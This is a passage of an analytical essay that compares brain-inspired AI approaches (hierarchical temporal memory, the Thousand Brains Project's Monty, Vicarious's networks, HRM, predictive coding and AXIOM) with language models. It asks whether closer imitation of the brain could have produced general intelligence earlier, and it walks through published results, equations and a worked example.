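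Hinton's opinion carries particular weight because he had believed for fifty years that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better. Time (2023) dates his change of mind to that February. On the CBMM panel he explained that he had been thinking about analog computing, in which weights would be physical properties of a device, as a way to save energy. This made him notice that engineers can make many copies of a digital network that behave identically, which they can't do with a brain. According to MIT Sloan, he also pointed out that a digital model can run on another machine if its hardware fails.

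He also thought that language models pack much more knowledge into far fewer connections than a brain has, and that they had weakened the old argument that brains learn more efficiently from little data. People who made that argument, he said, were comparing an MIT undergraduate with an untrained network. The difference is much smaller when the undergraduate and a trained language model are both given a new task. He concluded that digital networks are probably a better form of intelligence, but that evolution couldn't produce them because they use too much energy.

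This is a considered opinion, not an experiment. It supports the view that close imitation of the brain isn't necessary, but it doesn't show that closer imitation would have failed. He also formed it after language models had succeeded, so it is weak evidence of what a sensible researcher should have expected in 2010.

Hassabis told the same panel that he had come to a similar view four or five years earlier, when language models seemed to keep improving steadily as they were made larger. He had once expected machines to need a body or a simulated world to learn abstract concepts, but said "it just turns out, there is this other way to do it". He compared the internet to the coal and oil that powered the Industrial Revolution. On that comparison, language models after 2017 needed text that people had already written, and neuroscientists had no special access to it.

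### What language models left out

Language models are brain-derived only in the loosest of the four senses. Systems that stay closer to the brain keep features that language models dropped.

Language models don't use the local learning of predictive coding networks, though researchers have tested directly whether it could have replaced backpropagation. They also pass continuous numbers between their units instead of spikes. Zador and colleagues note that a typical cortical neuron may fire less than once a second, which saves energy because a spike uses several orders of magnitude more than silence. Language models lack the brain's loops too, since signals in a transformer run one way through the layers. One reason, according to Zador and colleagues, is that engineers have no efficient way to work out which connections in a looping network are responsible for a result.

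Language models also leave out cortical anatomy. Brains have many types of cell and specialised regions, including a hippocampus that stores new experiences quickly and a cortex that learns slowly. A language model repeats much the same layer design many times, and its weights normally stay fixed while people use it.

Language models lack the brain's energy efficiency. Zador and colleagues put the training of GPT-3 at over 1,000 megawatt-hours and the human brain at about 20 watts, so a brain would take roughly 5,700 years to use as much energy as the training run. When Harvard set up its Kempner Institute, Gershman suggested to the directors that, if they really wanted brain-inspired AI, they should limit the institute's computing budget to the wattage of a light bulb, but they didn't.

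Engineers may drop a useful feature because it doesn't suit their hardware. Hinton still thinks AI needs fast weights, temporary connection strengths that change with each new input. Engineers know how to program them, but today's chips are efficient largely because they process many inputs at once with the same weights, and fast weights would differ for each input.

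## What did projects built on theories of the cortex achieve?

Engineers who wanted to copy more of the brain than language models do often started with the cortex because of a proposal by the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle. He had found that neighbouring neurons in the cortex tend to share inputs and connect densely with one another. He then proposed that mammalian intelligence comes from a group of such neurons, the cortical column, that evolution copied many times.

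If Mountcastle was right, general intelligence might be much easier to build than it looks. A team would only have to work out what one column (a small patch of tissue) does, and could then get vision, touch, language and planning by copying it with different inputs. Some experiments support his idea. The visual cortex of blind people becomes active when they read Braille, and when researchers rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of young animals, it developed organisation like that normally seen in visual cortex.

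However, *Creating Intelligence* (2026), which tries to supply the common algorithm, points out that Mountcastle didn't think his theory covered other parts of the brain, such as the cerebellum, and never said what the algorithm was. So anyone who wanted to build on his idea had to guess the algorithm, and the guesses differed a lot.

### Predicting the next item in a sequence

Hawkins's company Numenta guessed that the cortex is mainly a memory for sequences. Numenta's algorithm, hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), learns to predict the next item in a stream of data. Language models also learn to predict the next item, so HTM can be compared with them unusually directly.

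Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model*, describe a network with a single layer of 2,048 minicolumns, which are thin stacks of cells much smaller than the columns in Hawkins's later work. Each minicolumn has 32 cells, all of which respond to the same input. When an item arrives, only the 40 minicolumns that match it best become active, about 2% of the total.

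There are about $2.4 \times 10^{84}$ ways to choose 40 columns out of 2,048, so the network won't run out of patterns. Two randomly chosen patterns share an average of $40 \times 40 / 2048 \approx 0.8$ columns, so the network is very unlikely to confuse them. It can also hold several predictions at once by overlaying their patterns.

The active columns represent the current item, and which cells fire within them depends on what came before it. When the network learns the sequences A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y, the letter B always activates the same 40 columns, but the cells that fire in those columns come to depend on whether B followed A or X.

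This works because of the cells' dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives signals. Each cell has several dendritic segments with synapses from other cells in the layer. If $S_d$ is the set of cells connected to segment $d$, and $A_t$ is the set of cells active at time $t$, the cell enters a predicted state when, for at least one of its segments,

$$|S_d \cap A_t| > 15$$

A cell in the predicted state doesn't fire until its column becomes active. It then fires before its neighbours and silences them. If no cell in an active column was in the predicted state, all 32 fire. A fully expected letter therefore activates 40 cells, and a completely unexpected one activates 1,280.

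Suppose a cell in one of C's columns has a segment with synapses from 32 of the 40 cells that fire for B after A. When B next follows A, all 32 are active, well over the threshold, and the cell predicts C. When B follows X, mostly different cells fire in the same columns. If the network picked those cells at random, only about one of the 32 would be active, and the segment would not respond. The cells that fire for C therefore also differ between the two sequences, which lets the network predict D in one and Y in the other. The segment would still respond to B after A if any 16 of the 40 cells failed.

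Each synapse has a "permanence" between 0 and 1 and only counts as connected above 0.5. When a cell's prediction comes true, the learning rule adds 0.1 to the permanence of each synapse on the responsible segment whose input was active, and lowers the rest. A new synapse starts at 0.21, so it needs three reinforcements before it has any effect. If no cell in the column was predicted, the rule reinforces the segment that came closest to predicting one. Unlike backpropagation, the rule does not use an overall error. Cui and colleagues did not derive it from a cost function, and said other formulas might work as well or better.

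### How HTM compared with recurrent networks

Cui and colleagues compared HTM with several other methods, most importantly long short-term memory (LSTM), the leading design for sequences at the time. An LSTM is a network with loops that carry information from one step to the next and gates that control what it keeps.

In the first test, the methods read a stream of short sequences, with a random symbol between each, and had to predict each sequence's last element. Only HTM and an LSTM that the researchers regularly retrained on the last 9,000 elements reached perfect accuracy. HTM got there faster and saw each element only once. When the researchers swapped the endings, HTM adapted much faster than the retrained LSTM. An LSTM that learned continuously also adapted quickly but never reached perfect accuracy. Removing up to 30% of HTM's cells did not hurt its performance, while the other networks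 got worse after losing a small share of theirs.

The second test was to forecast demand for taxis in New York two and a half hours ahead, using real passenger counts for each half-hour. HTM did about as well as LSTM, and both had much lower errors than the other methods. Cui and colleagues had tuned the LSTM extensively by hand for this task but left HTM's settings as they were in the artificial tests. They then altered the data, cutting passenger numbers by 20% on weekday mornings and raising them by 20% on weekday nights. HTM's error came back down within about two weeks, while the LSTM's stayed high for much longer.

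These are good results for quick, continuous learning, which language models still don't do well. But they are weak evidence of how the methods would compare at a larger size, because the LSTM had only 20 internal units and HTM had 65,536 cells. HTM also had weaknesses that matter for language. When the researchers replaced an element inside each sequence with a random symbol, HTM lost the context and its accuracy fell to about 50%. On a small artificial grammar it scored 98.4%, while the LSTM scored 100%. Cui and colleagues explain that HTM approximates a grammar by memorising example sentences, so it may need many more examples to learn rules that can produce sentences of any length.

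HTM seems to have a deeper problem with generalisation. In the artificial tests, each symbol had a random pattern of columns, so two symbols shared almost no columns and HTM could not apply what it learned about one to the other. For numbers, Numenta's engineers wrote encoders that gave similar values similar patterns. Language models don't require such encoders, because training gives related words related representations.

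Cui and colleagues also thought HTM had an advantage when a sequence could end in several ways. HTM learned to predict all four possible endings and the LSTM didn't, because they had encoded symbols for the LSTM in a way that blurs several predictions together. They noted that giving the LSTM a separate output for each possible symbol would fix this, but thought it would work badly with many symbols. Language models do this with vocabularies of tens of thousands of pieces of text, and it works very well.

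Cui and colleagues tested HTM only on simple streams of symbols or numbers, and left open whether it could handle speech or video. They list anomaly detection, which means spotting unusual events in a data stream, as a practical use, and Numenta created the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark to test it. Anomaly detection suits HTM because an unexpected input activates 32 times as many cells as an expected one, but it is far narrower than general intelligence.

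HTM was also meant to be a theory of the brain. *Sequence learning, prediction, and replay in networks of spiking neurons* (2021) rebuilt it from more realistic neurons with local learning rules, and the new model could still predict and replay complex sequences. This shows that biological neurons could run something like HTM, but not whether the cortex does. The new model was meant to make that easier to test against recordings of brain activity.

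### Learning objects by moving over them

Hawkins's next theory, the Thousand Brains Theory, gave each cortical column a much larger role. It proposes that every column learns models of whole objects by combining what it senses with information about how the eye or finger is moving. The column stores these models in reference frames, which are coordinate systems attached to the object. The theory extends this to abstract subjects, including mathematics. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes a design for software based on the theory. Hawkins's team named the first version Monty, after Mountcastle.

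Monty has sensor modules, a motor system, and learning modules that correspond to cortical columns. A sensor module senses a small patch of a surface and outputs the location, orientation, colour and curvature of a single point. As the sensor moves over an object during training, a learning module stores each of these observations at the matching place in the object's reference frame.

To recognise an object, the learning module keeps a long list of hypotheses, each consisting of an object, its rotation $R$ and the sensor's location $x$ on it. If the sensor moves by $v$, each hypothesis updates its location:

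$$x_t = x_{t-1} + R^{-1}v_t$$

The module then compares the new reading with what it has stored near that location, and raises or lowers the evidence for the hypothesis. Only a mismatch in surface orientation can lower the evidence, so Monty can recognise a mug in an unfamiliar colour. If it can't distinguish between a mug and a soup can, it can move the sensor to where a mug's handle should be.

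*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) contains the first published measurements of how well Monty works. The researchers trained Monty in a simulator on 77 common household objects, each from 14 angles.

| Test condition | Objects recognised | Median error in judging rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations seen in training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noisy readings | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
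| Noise and new rotations | 88.1% | 6° |
| Noise, new rotations and every object bright blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The blue condition is the most impressive, because many of the objects would be hard even for people to tell apart without their colours and textures.

Leadholm and colleagues also compared Monty with vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images. After one view of each object, Monty recognised about 50% of them, against about 30% for a transformer trained from scratch and 1.3% for guessing. A transformer pretrained on 14 million images matched Monty at naming objects but was worse at judging their rotation. Monty's advantage was largest when the systems learned objects one at a time, because the transformer overwrote what it had learned about earlier objects while Monty retained most of its earlier learning.

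Training Monty also took roughly 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations than training the transformer that matched it. That number includes the transformer's earlier training on 14 million images in more than 21,000 categories, which gave it far more general knowledge than Monty. Monty's designers had also built in the assumption that objects are three-dimensional and keep their shape when they turn, which the transformer had to learn from about a thousand images. Leadholm and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, although they say their main aim wasn't to prove Monty better than other systems.

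Monty's scope is still narrow. Leadholm and colleagues' tests left out moving objects, objects made of other objects, and actions that change the world. Monty also had the correct labels during training, although the plan is for it to learn without them. *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) reports that Monty doesn't record the order in which it senses features, so a sensor crossing the same features in the opposite direction gathers the same evidence. This is odd for a project led by Hawkins, who wrote in *On Intelligence* that the brain's memory differs from a computer's partly because it stores sequences.

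Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the team was working on objects made of parts and had a prototype link to another physics simulator. Its applied work included medical ultrasound. Thousand Brains Project's *2025/12* (2025), a recorded question session, includes questions about how soon Monty will be able to learn language and how it would reach abstract thought and planning. Language models could write essays before the first version of Monty existed.

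### Reading distorted letters and playing Breakout

Vicarious, a start-up in California, also drew on the cortex but used a different algorithm. Its co-founder Dileep George had helped found Numenta. In 2013 the company announced that it could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out bots, 90% of the time. Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI* reported that Luis von Ahn, who co-invented the CAPTCHA, had received as many as 50 such claims over a decade. The company did not publish the research in a journal until its *Science* paper of October 2017.

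The program, called a recursive cortical network, is a generative model, meaning it models how letters produce the lines in a picture. To read a CAPTCHA, it looks for the arrangement of letters that best explains those lines. Its units pass messages to one another, and each unit keeps revising its estimate based on its neighbours' estimates. The same process separates the letters and identifies them, so overlapping letters are much less of a problem than for a program that has to separate them first.

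*A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* reports that the network beat deep neural networks on a hard test of reading text in photographs while learning from 300 times less data. The network also broke the text CAPTCHAs of the day. George credited structure copied from the brain. "Nature created a scaffold over millions of years of evolution," he told Live Science, and his team put that scaffold into the model so that it could learn quickly.

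The recursive cortical network's success at reading letters was an achievement in computer vision, but designers know in advance what kind of structure to expect in that task. Vicarious thought general intelligence required models that were hierarchical, built from reusable parts and able to answer many kinds of question about a scene, but the evidence for its network came from vision alone.

The company's other notable system was less directly based on the cortex. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that learns cause and effect among objects, such as what happens when a ball hits a brick, and reasons backwards from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. The researchers trained it on Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and tested it on changed versions of the game without further training.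 It learned faster and adapted better than two neural networks trained by trial and error, but the knowledge it carried over was still specific to Breakout.

Neither system developed into a general AI. Vicarious turned to robotics and later became part of Intrinsic, a robotics software company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

### Did the brain-inspired part do the work?

Hardly any of these comparisons tested whether the brain-inspired part of the system was responsible for its performance. When HTM beats a small LSTM, for example, the reason could be its dendrites, its much greater size or just that it learns continuously. To find out, researchers have to run an ablation, in which they remove the brain-inspired part, leave the rest unchanged and measure how much worse the system gets.

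ARC Prize did this for a more recent system. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) described a small network (HRM) with 27 million parameters, inspired by the way the brain processes information at several levels and speeds. One module plans slowly, while another works quickly on the details. HRM learned from only about 1,000 examples and could solve hard Sudokus and find its way through mazes. Sapient, the Singapore lab that built it, also reported 41% on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of ARC Prize puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

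ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested HRM on puzzles that nobody could have trained on. HRM scored 32%, which ARC Prize called impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's researchers then replaced the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else the same. The transformer scored within about five points of HRM, even though nobody had tuned it and HRM used more computation.

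An outer loop that the original paper had said less about made a much bigger difference. It feeds the model's answer back in so that the model can improve it. Allowing one round of improvement during training raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes gave twice the score of one pass.

Other work also suggests that HRM's gains came largely from repetition, not hierarchy. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) interprets the later analyses this way. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won a 2025 paper award from ARC Prize, replaces HRM's two modules with a single network of about 7 million parameters and scores about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared HRM with other networks on Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI-2. It found that networks with loops did better than networks without them, but a simpler looping transformer did about as well as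 HRM.

A supporter of brain-inspired AI could fairly answer that loops are brain-like too, and that language models lack them. But engineers didn't need the brain to think of repeating a calculation, and ARC Prize notes that an earlier machine-learning design, the Universal Transformer, already had a similar loop.

The tests also showed how far HRM was from general intelligence. Each puzzle has an identifying code, and the model learns during training which rule goes with which code. It can't attempt a puzzle whose code it hasn't trained on, whereas a language model can at least try a new puzzle that a user types in.

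### Why none of them became general

Each of these systems did something well, and several needed much less data than a conventional network. Their designers saved data by building in knowledge about the task, such as three-dimensional space for Monty or the way lines form letters for the recursive cortical network, which is probably also part of why the systems stayed narrow. Built-in knowledge helps most when data is scarce. Monty's advantage over the transformer shrank as data grew, and the transformer caught up at naming objects after pre-training on 14 million images. Language modelling had even more data, and nobody knew what structure to build in for all the subjects people write about.

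None of these tests refutes Mountcastle's idea of a common cortical algorithm, because each tested only one guess at what that algorithm is. The people who made the guess usually ran the test, on tasks that suited it. HTM's developers tested it on short sequences, Monty's developers tested it on objects, and Vicarious tested its networks on text and a game. HRM was the only one that an outside group took apart to see which parts mattered. Nobody in this work tested whether any of these algorithms could learn language, or whether one of them could handle sight, language and planning together, which was the appeal of a common algorithm.

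Language models support Mountcastle's broader idea in one respect. They use one learning method and nearly identical layers for translation, arithmetic, programming and much else, so a single algorithm can cover a very wide range of tasks without being the one the cortex uses.

Supporters can also reply that the cortical projects never had a comparable trial. Monty had about 4 million parameters after learning all 77 objects, and GPT-3 had more than 40,000 times as many. The project's team is also small enough that its review of early 2026 lists the arrival of one software engineer among its highlights. These differences don't show whether more money would have helped. Leadholm and colleagues call Monty "nascent" and an imperfect version of what they have in mind, and it would be unfair to judge the whole approach by a first prototype.

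But language models didn't start out with a huge trial either. Developers kept paying for bigger ones because each increase in size made them better at more things. The cortical projects have no such record. When Leadholm and colleagues gave Monty more learning modules, it needed fewer steps to recognise an object, but its accuracy stayed about the same. The computation needed to recognise an object also grows in proportion to the number of objects Monty knows, though they hope to fix this by merging models. Cui and colleagues described HTM as being at "a very early stage", and about a decade later Leadholm and colleagues wrote much the same about Monty.

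Even if this approach is right, it would probably have shown broad competence late, which is another reason to doubt that it could have reached general intelligence before language models. Leadholm and colleagues argue that people learn about physical objects first and later use that knowledge to make sense of language, and the project follows the same order.

It's also unclear which system a generous backer would have paid to scale up. The obvious choice in 2011 would have been HTM, whose learning algorithms Numenta described in a white paper that year. But by 2024 Hawkins's team was building Monty, which doesn't use HTM's sequence memory.

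## Could predictive coding have replaced the training method behind language models?

To use HTM or Monty, engineers had to give up ordinary neural networks and all the tools built for them. Predictive coding is a smaller change, because engineers can keep the network and the data and replace only backpropagation. Each weight then changes in response to signals from the two units it connects. If this had worked well enough in the 2010s, the first general system might have been a language model that learned somewhat as the cortex is thought to.

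### A goal and a method with similar names

Predicting the next piece of text is a training goal that developers could in principle pursue with any learning method, including predictive coding. In predictive coding, each layer of a network predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer at the same moment, so the network's task need not involve the future. One of the best-known predictive coding networks, for example, learned to label pictures of handwritten digits.

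The name "contrastive predictive coding" adds to the confusion. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Predictive Coding: a Theoretical and Experimental Review*, describe the method as training a model to predict its own future internal states instead of future observations. Engineers normally use backpropagation for this training.

Predictive processing, the theory of the brain, includes both a goal, which is to predict the next input, and a learning method, which uses local errors. The success of language models is evidence that predicting the next input is a very good goal for learning, but it isn't evidence for or against learning from local errors.

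### How a predictive coding network learns

The standard model of predictive coding is the one Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed in 1999 for the visual cortex. Each area predicts the activity of the area below it and sends the prediction down. The lower area sends back only the error in the prediction. This could explain why some neurons respond strongly to a short line and go quiet when the line gets longer. In natural scenes a short edge is usually part of a longer one, so the higher area predicts the long line well and little error remains. The model needed no labels, and *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* notes that the representations it learned from natural images resemble those in visual cortex.

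To train such a network on labelled examples, Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, turned it around. They put the input at the top and the correct answer at the bottom, so that predictions run from input to output as in an ordinary network. Let $x_\ell$ be the activity of layer $\ell$, counting from the input, and $W_\ell$ the weights leading into it. The prediction error at that layer is

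$$\varepsilon_\ell = x_\ell - W_\ell f(x_{\ell-1})$$

and the energy of the network is half the sum of the squared errors:

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_\ell \|\varepsilon_\ell\|^2$$

Training on an example has two phases. First the trainer fixes the input and the correct output, and the activities in between settle to reduce the energy while the weights stay still. Then the weights change to reduce it further. Song, Millidge and colleagues, in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, give the two rules as

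$$\Delta x_\ell = \gamma\,[-\varepsilon_\ell + f'(x_\ell) \circ W_{\ell+1}^T \varepsilon_{\ell+1}], \qquad \Delta W_\ell = \alpha\, \varepsilon_\ell f(x_{\ell-1})^T$$

where $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are step sizes and $\circ$ multiplies element by element. The change in a weight depends only on the error at one end of the connection and the activity at the other.

We can see this in a network with one input unit, one hidden unit and one output unit. Let $f(x) = x$, the input be 1, the first weight $w_1 = 1$ and the second $w_2 = 2$. The network predicts a hidden activity of 1 and an output of 2. Suppose the correct output is 4.5.

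Before settling, the hidden unit is at 1, its error is 0, and the output error is 2.5, so the energy is 3.125. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the first step moves the hidden unit by $0.1 \times (0 + 2 \times 2.5) = 0.5$, to 1.5. The second step moves it to 1.75, and further steps bring it closer to 2. At 2, the hidden error is $2 - 1 = 1$ and the output error is $4.5 - 4 = 0.5$. The two pulls on the hidden unit balance, since $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, and the energy has fallen to 0.625.

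With $\alpha = 0.1$, the first weight increases by $0.1 \times 1 \times 1 = 0.1$ and the second by $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 0.1$. For the same input, the network now outputs $1.1 \times 2.1 = 2.31$, a little closer to 4.5.

### When the result matches backpropagation

Backpropagation would change the same weights differently. It uses the original output error of 2.5 and passes it back through the second weight to get an error of 5 for the hidden unit. It then increases the first weight by 0.5 and the second by 0.25.

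Whittington and Bogacz found three conditions under which the two methods converge. If the network already gives the right answer, neither method changes anything. If the answer is nearly right, the activities barely move during settling and the weight changes are similar. They can also make the methods agree on any example by giving the output error much less influence than the other errors, which amounts to dividing it by a large number, and raising the learning rate to compensate. Dividing by 100 in the small network gives this:

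| Method | Change to first weight | Change to second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive coding | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Predictive coding with weak output error | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Backpropagation | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*, extended the approximation to any network without loops, including convolutional networks and LSTMs unrolled over time. They matched backpropagation exactly by keeping every prediction at its original value while the activities settle. In the small network, the output error then stays at 2.5 and the hidden unit settles where its error is 5, as in backpropagation. A brain would need a way to keep the old predictions while its neurons' activity changed.

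Predictive coding gained respect in machine learning because it could match backpropagation's weight changes, but that match also weakened the reason for using it. A method that computes the same weight changes trains the same network, so predictive coding can only be worthwhile if it computes them more efficiently or does something useful when its changes differ.

Predictive coding's advantage in biological realism is also smaller than it first appears. *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* (Rosenbaum, 2021) explains that people usually call backpropagation implausible because each weight's update depends on activity in all the deeper layers. But backpropagation becomes local too if feedback connections carry the gradients backward through the network. These connections must then have the same strengths as the forward ones, and real neurons have no obvious way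 to arrange that. Whittington and Bogacz's network also needs matching connections in both directions. Its learning rule changes both by the same amount, so they stay equal if they start equal.

### What the settling costs

Backpropagation needs one backward pass for each training step. Millidge and colleagues estimate that a single settling step in a predictive coding network takes about as much computation as that pass, and the network needs many settling steps. Whittington and Bogacz used 20 for a network with two hidden layers. In later work on image recognition, the best number of settling steps was roughly the number of layers, which makes sense because the error at the output has to travel back through all of them. GPT-3 has 96 layers. By that rule of thumb, each training step would have needed roughly as much computation as a hundred backward passes, for a model that was already one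 of the most expensive anyone had trained.

In *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation*, Zahid, Guo and Fountas (2023) calculated bounds on the running time of the main variants of predictive coding and found that none could be faster than backpropagation. They concluded that predictive coding in its current forms had less potential as a direct replacement than its supporters had thought. All three worked for Huawei, which designs chips and had no obvious reason to want a pessimistic answer.

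Better algorithms can make predictive coding faster. A 2025 reformulation by Cédric Goemaere and colleagues, which lets the errors settle instead of the activities, made simulations more than 100 times faster than the usual predictive coding procedure, though this was not an improvement on backpropagation. Special hardware in which all the layers settle at once might also help. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (2026) makes that claim in its title, but acknowledges that researchers still disagree about whether predictive coding has any computational advantage, and that engineers have spent years optimising today's chips for backpropagation.

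### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

Predictive coding did well in the first tests because they were easy. Whittington and Bogacz trained a predictive coding network on MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of handwritten digits, and it misread 1.7% to 1.8% of the digits held back for testing. An ordinary network of the same size trained with backpropagation did equally well.

Results on MNIST are weak evidence of how a method will do on harder tasks. In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues tested other brain-inspired substitutes for backpropagation. These did well on MNIST but much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A few months later, *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* argued for a more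 hopeful view, based on a rule in which the feedback connections share only the signs of the forward weights. Neither paper tested predictive coding, so their results are evidence about the wider family of local learning rules.

Predictive coding itself stayed on small datasets for several more years. In 2020 Millidge and colleagues acknowledged that their networks were small and performed below the state of the art, as did the versions they trained with backpropagation. In 2024 Luca Pinchetti and colleagues published a benchmark and presented scaling as a challenge for the field. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 small pictures in 200 categories, their best network's first guess was wrong 58.85% of the time.

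The main obstacle was depth. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (Qi, Forasassi and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance fell sharply beyond five to seven layers. The errors became exponentially unequal across layers, so nearly all the correction went to the layers near the output. Their fixes cut the error rate on Tiny ImageNet to 44.69%.

Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, found two separate causes. One affects only methods that settle. As a network gets deeper, the energy comes to resemble a steep-sided valley with a long, nearly flat bottom, and the activities take many more steps to reach the lowest point. The other is an old problem in deep learning, in which the activities shrink to nothing or blow up as they pass through many layers. Engineers had long known how to control this in networks trained with backpropagation, but predictive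 coding researchers had mostly overlooked it.

Innocenti and colleagues fixed only the second problem, using a way of scaling the weights borrowed from research on backpropagation, but that was enough to train networks of up to 128 layers. Accuracy reached about 98% on MNIST within five passes through the data and about 89% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. But MNIST doesn't require depth, and Whittington and Bogacz had slightly exceeded 98% in 2017 with two hidden layers, so the result shows that very deep predictive coding networks can be stable but not that their depth is useful.

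Two papers report other solutions to the depth problem. In *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding*, Seely and Gould (2026) add a memory of past errors to each layer. Their method matched backpropagation in networks of up to 128 layers, including narrow ones, where plain predictive coding does badly. *Error Highways* (2026) also reports training very deep networks.

The first full-size ImageNet result also came in 2026, when Kerjan, Høier and Scellier trained a ten-layer convolutional network in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*. They nudged the output slightly toward the correct answer, rather than fixing it there, and let the network settle. Then they nudged the output slightly away from the answer and let the network settle again. They calculated the weight changes from the difference between the two settled states.

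The predictive coding network's top five guesses missed the correct label 13.23% of the time, against 12.20% for the same network trained with backpropagation. For the top guess alone, the error rates were 33.81% and 32.35%. These gaps are small, which makes it hard to argue that local learning can't work at this scale. However, the predictive coding network's top-five error was only modestly better than the 15.3% of the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Predictive coding in 2026 was therefore roughly where backpropagation had been in 2012, even with the benefit of what engineers had learned in between.

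### Transformers and text

Predictive coding was even further behind on language. *Meta predictive learning model of languages in neural circuits* (2023) trained recurrent networks, the looping design that preceded transformers, on the Penn Treebank, a small, old collection of English text. It compared them with recurrent networks trained with backpropagation and with a single-block transformer. Innocenti's thesis, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), still described it as unknown whether predictive coding could train even a shallow standard transformer.

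Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, came closest. They connected the end of a single transformer block back to its beginning, so that the signal goes around the loop until it stops changing. Extra trips around the loop take the place of the extra layers in an ordinary network, and an error never has to travel far. They trained the model on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and on WikiText-103, which comes from Wikipedia.

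The usual measure for such models is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely pieces of text the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

| Text | Predictive coding | Same looping model, gradient from the settled state |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 12.96 | 13.33 |
| WikiText-103 | 110.83 | 112.59 |

So predictive coding did as well as the alternative, or slightly better. But the alternative was the same looping design with its gradient calculated by a known shortcut, so the result doesn't show how either would compare with the method developers use, a standard transformer trained with ordinary backpropagation. Ordinary settling was also too slow on a transformer block, so Salvatori and Forasassi replaced part of it with a calculation that took 150 internal steps for TinyStories and 400 for WikiText-103. It is hard to picture a group of neurons doing that calculation.

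The model has 8.7 million parameters and can process up to 128 tokens of text at a time. GPT-3, released six years earlier, had about 20,000 times as many parameters. Nobody knows whether predictive coding would keep up with backpropagation as models grew to that size, and its earlier trouble with deep networks is a reason not to assume it would.

### Active inference and AXIOM

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, made prediction part of a much more general theory. In this theory, the brain reduces a quantity called variational free energy, which measures how badly its internal model accounts for what it senses. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) derives the rules of predictive coding from this idea. Under simple assumptions about noise, the free energy simplifies to a sum of squared prediction errors like the one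 above.

Active inference extends the theory to behaviour. An agent can reduce a mismatch by changing its beliefs or by changing the world to fit them. A person who expects to be warm but feels cold can put on a coat. In practice, the designer specifies which observations the agent prefers, and the agent chooses actions that should produce them or reduce its uncertainty. A general agent has to decide what to do as well as recognise what is in front of it, and predictive coding alone does not cover choosing actions.

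*AXIOM* (2025), from the company VERSES, is one of the most ambitious attempts to build such an agent. It learns to play simple video games from pixels. One component divides the picture into objects and adds new ones when they appear. A second learns a small set of typical motions, such as falling, sliding and bouncing. A third learns how objects affect each other and which interactions lead to rewards. AXIOM updates all of this one frame at a time by Bayesian inference, without backpropagation.

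AXIOM's developers tested it on Gameworld 10k, a set of games that gives an agent only 10,000 interactions to learn each one. They reported that it did at least as well as two deep-learning agents, DreamerV3 and BBF, with far fewer parameters. This is good evidence that the design learns quickly, but the developers built the benchmark and ran the comparison themselves. Like Monty's designers, they also built in basic assumptions about objects and how they interact, while the deep-learning agents had to learn these things from pixels.

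AXIOM is also only loosely connected to predictive coding networks. Both draw on Friston's theory, but AXIOM consists of statistical mixture models, not layers of neurons passing errors. Its success in games therefore isn't evidence that predictive coding could train a language model. Nobody has shown that AXIOM's components could represent something like an argument or a joke.

### Did it offer anything that backpropagation lacked?

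In *Predictive Coding: Towards a Future of Deep Learning beyond Backpropagation?*, Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022) argue for predictive coding by pointing out that a single network can classify, generate examples and recall stored patterns, and that its units can have any pattern of connections.

Whittington and Bogacz showed this flexibility in a tiny network trained on noisy pairs of numbers. Given either number of a pair, the network settled on an estimate of the other. It was only slightly less accurate than the best method for each direction. Using one network for both directions is convenient, but an engineer could instead train two ordinary networks, one for each direction.

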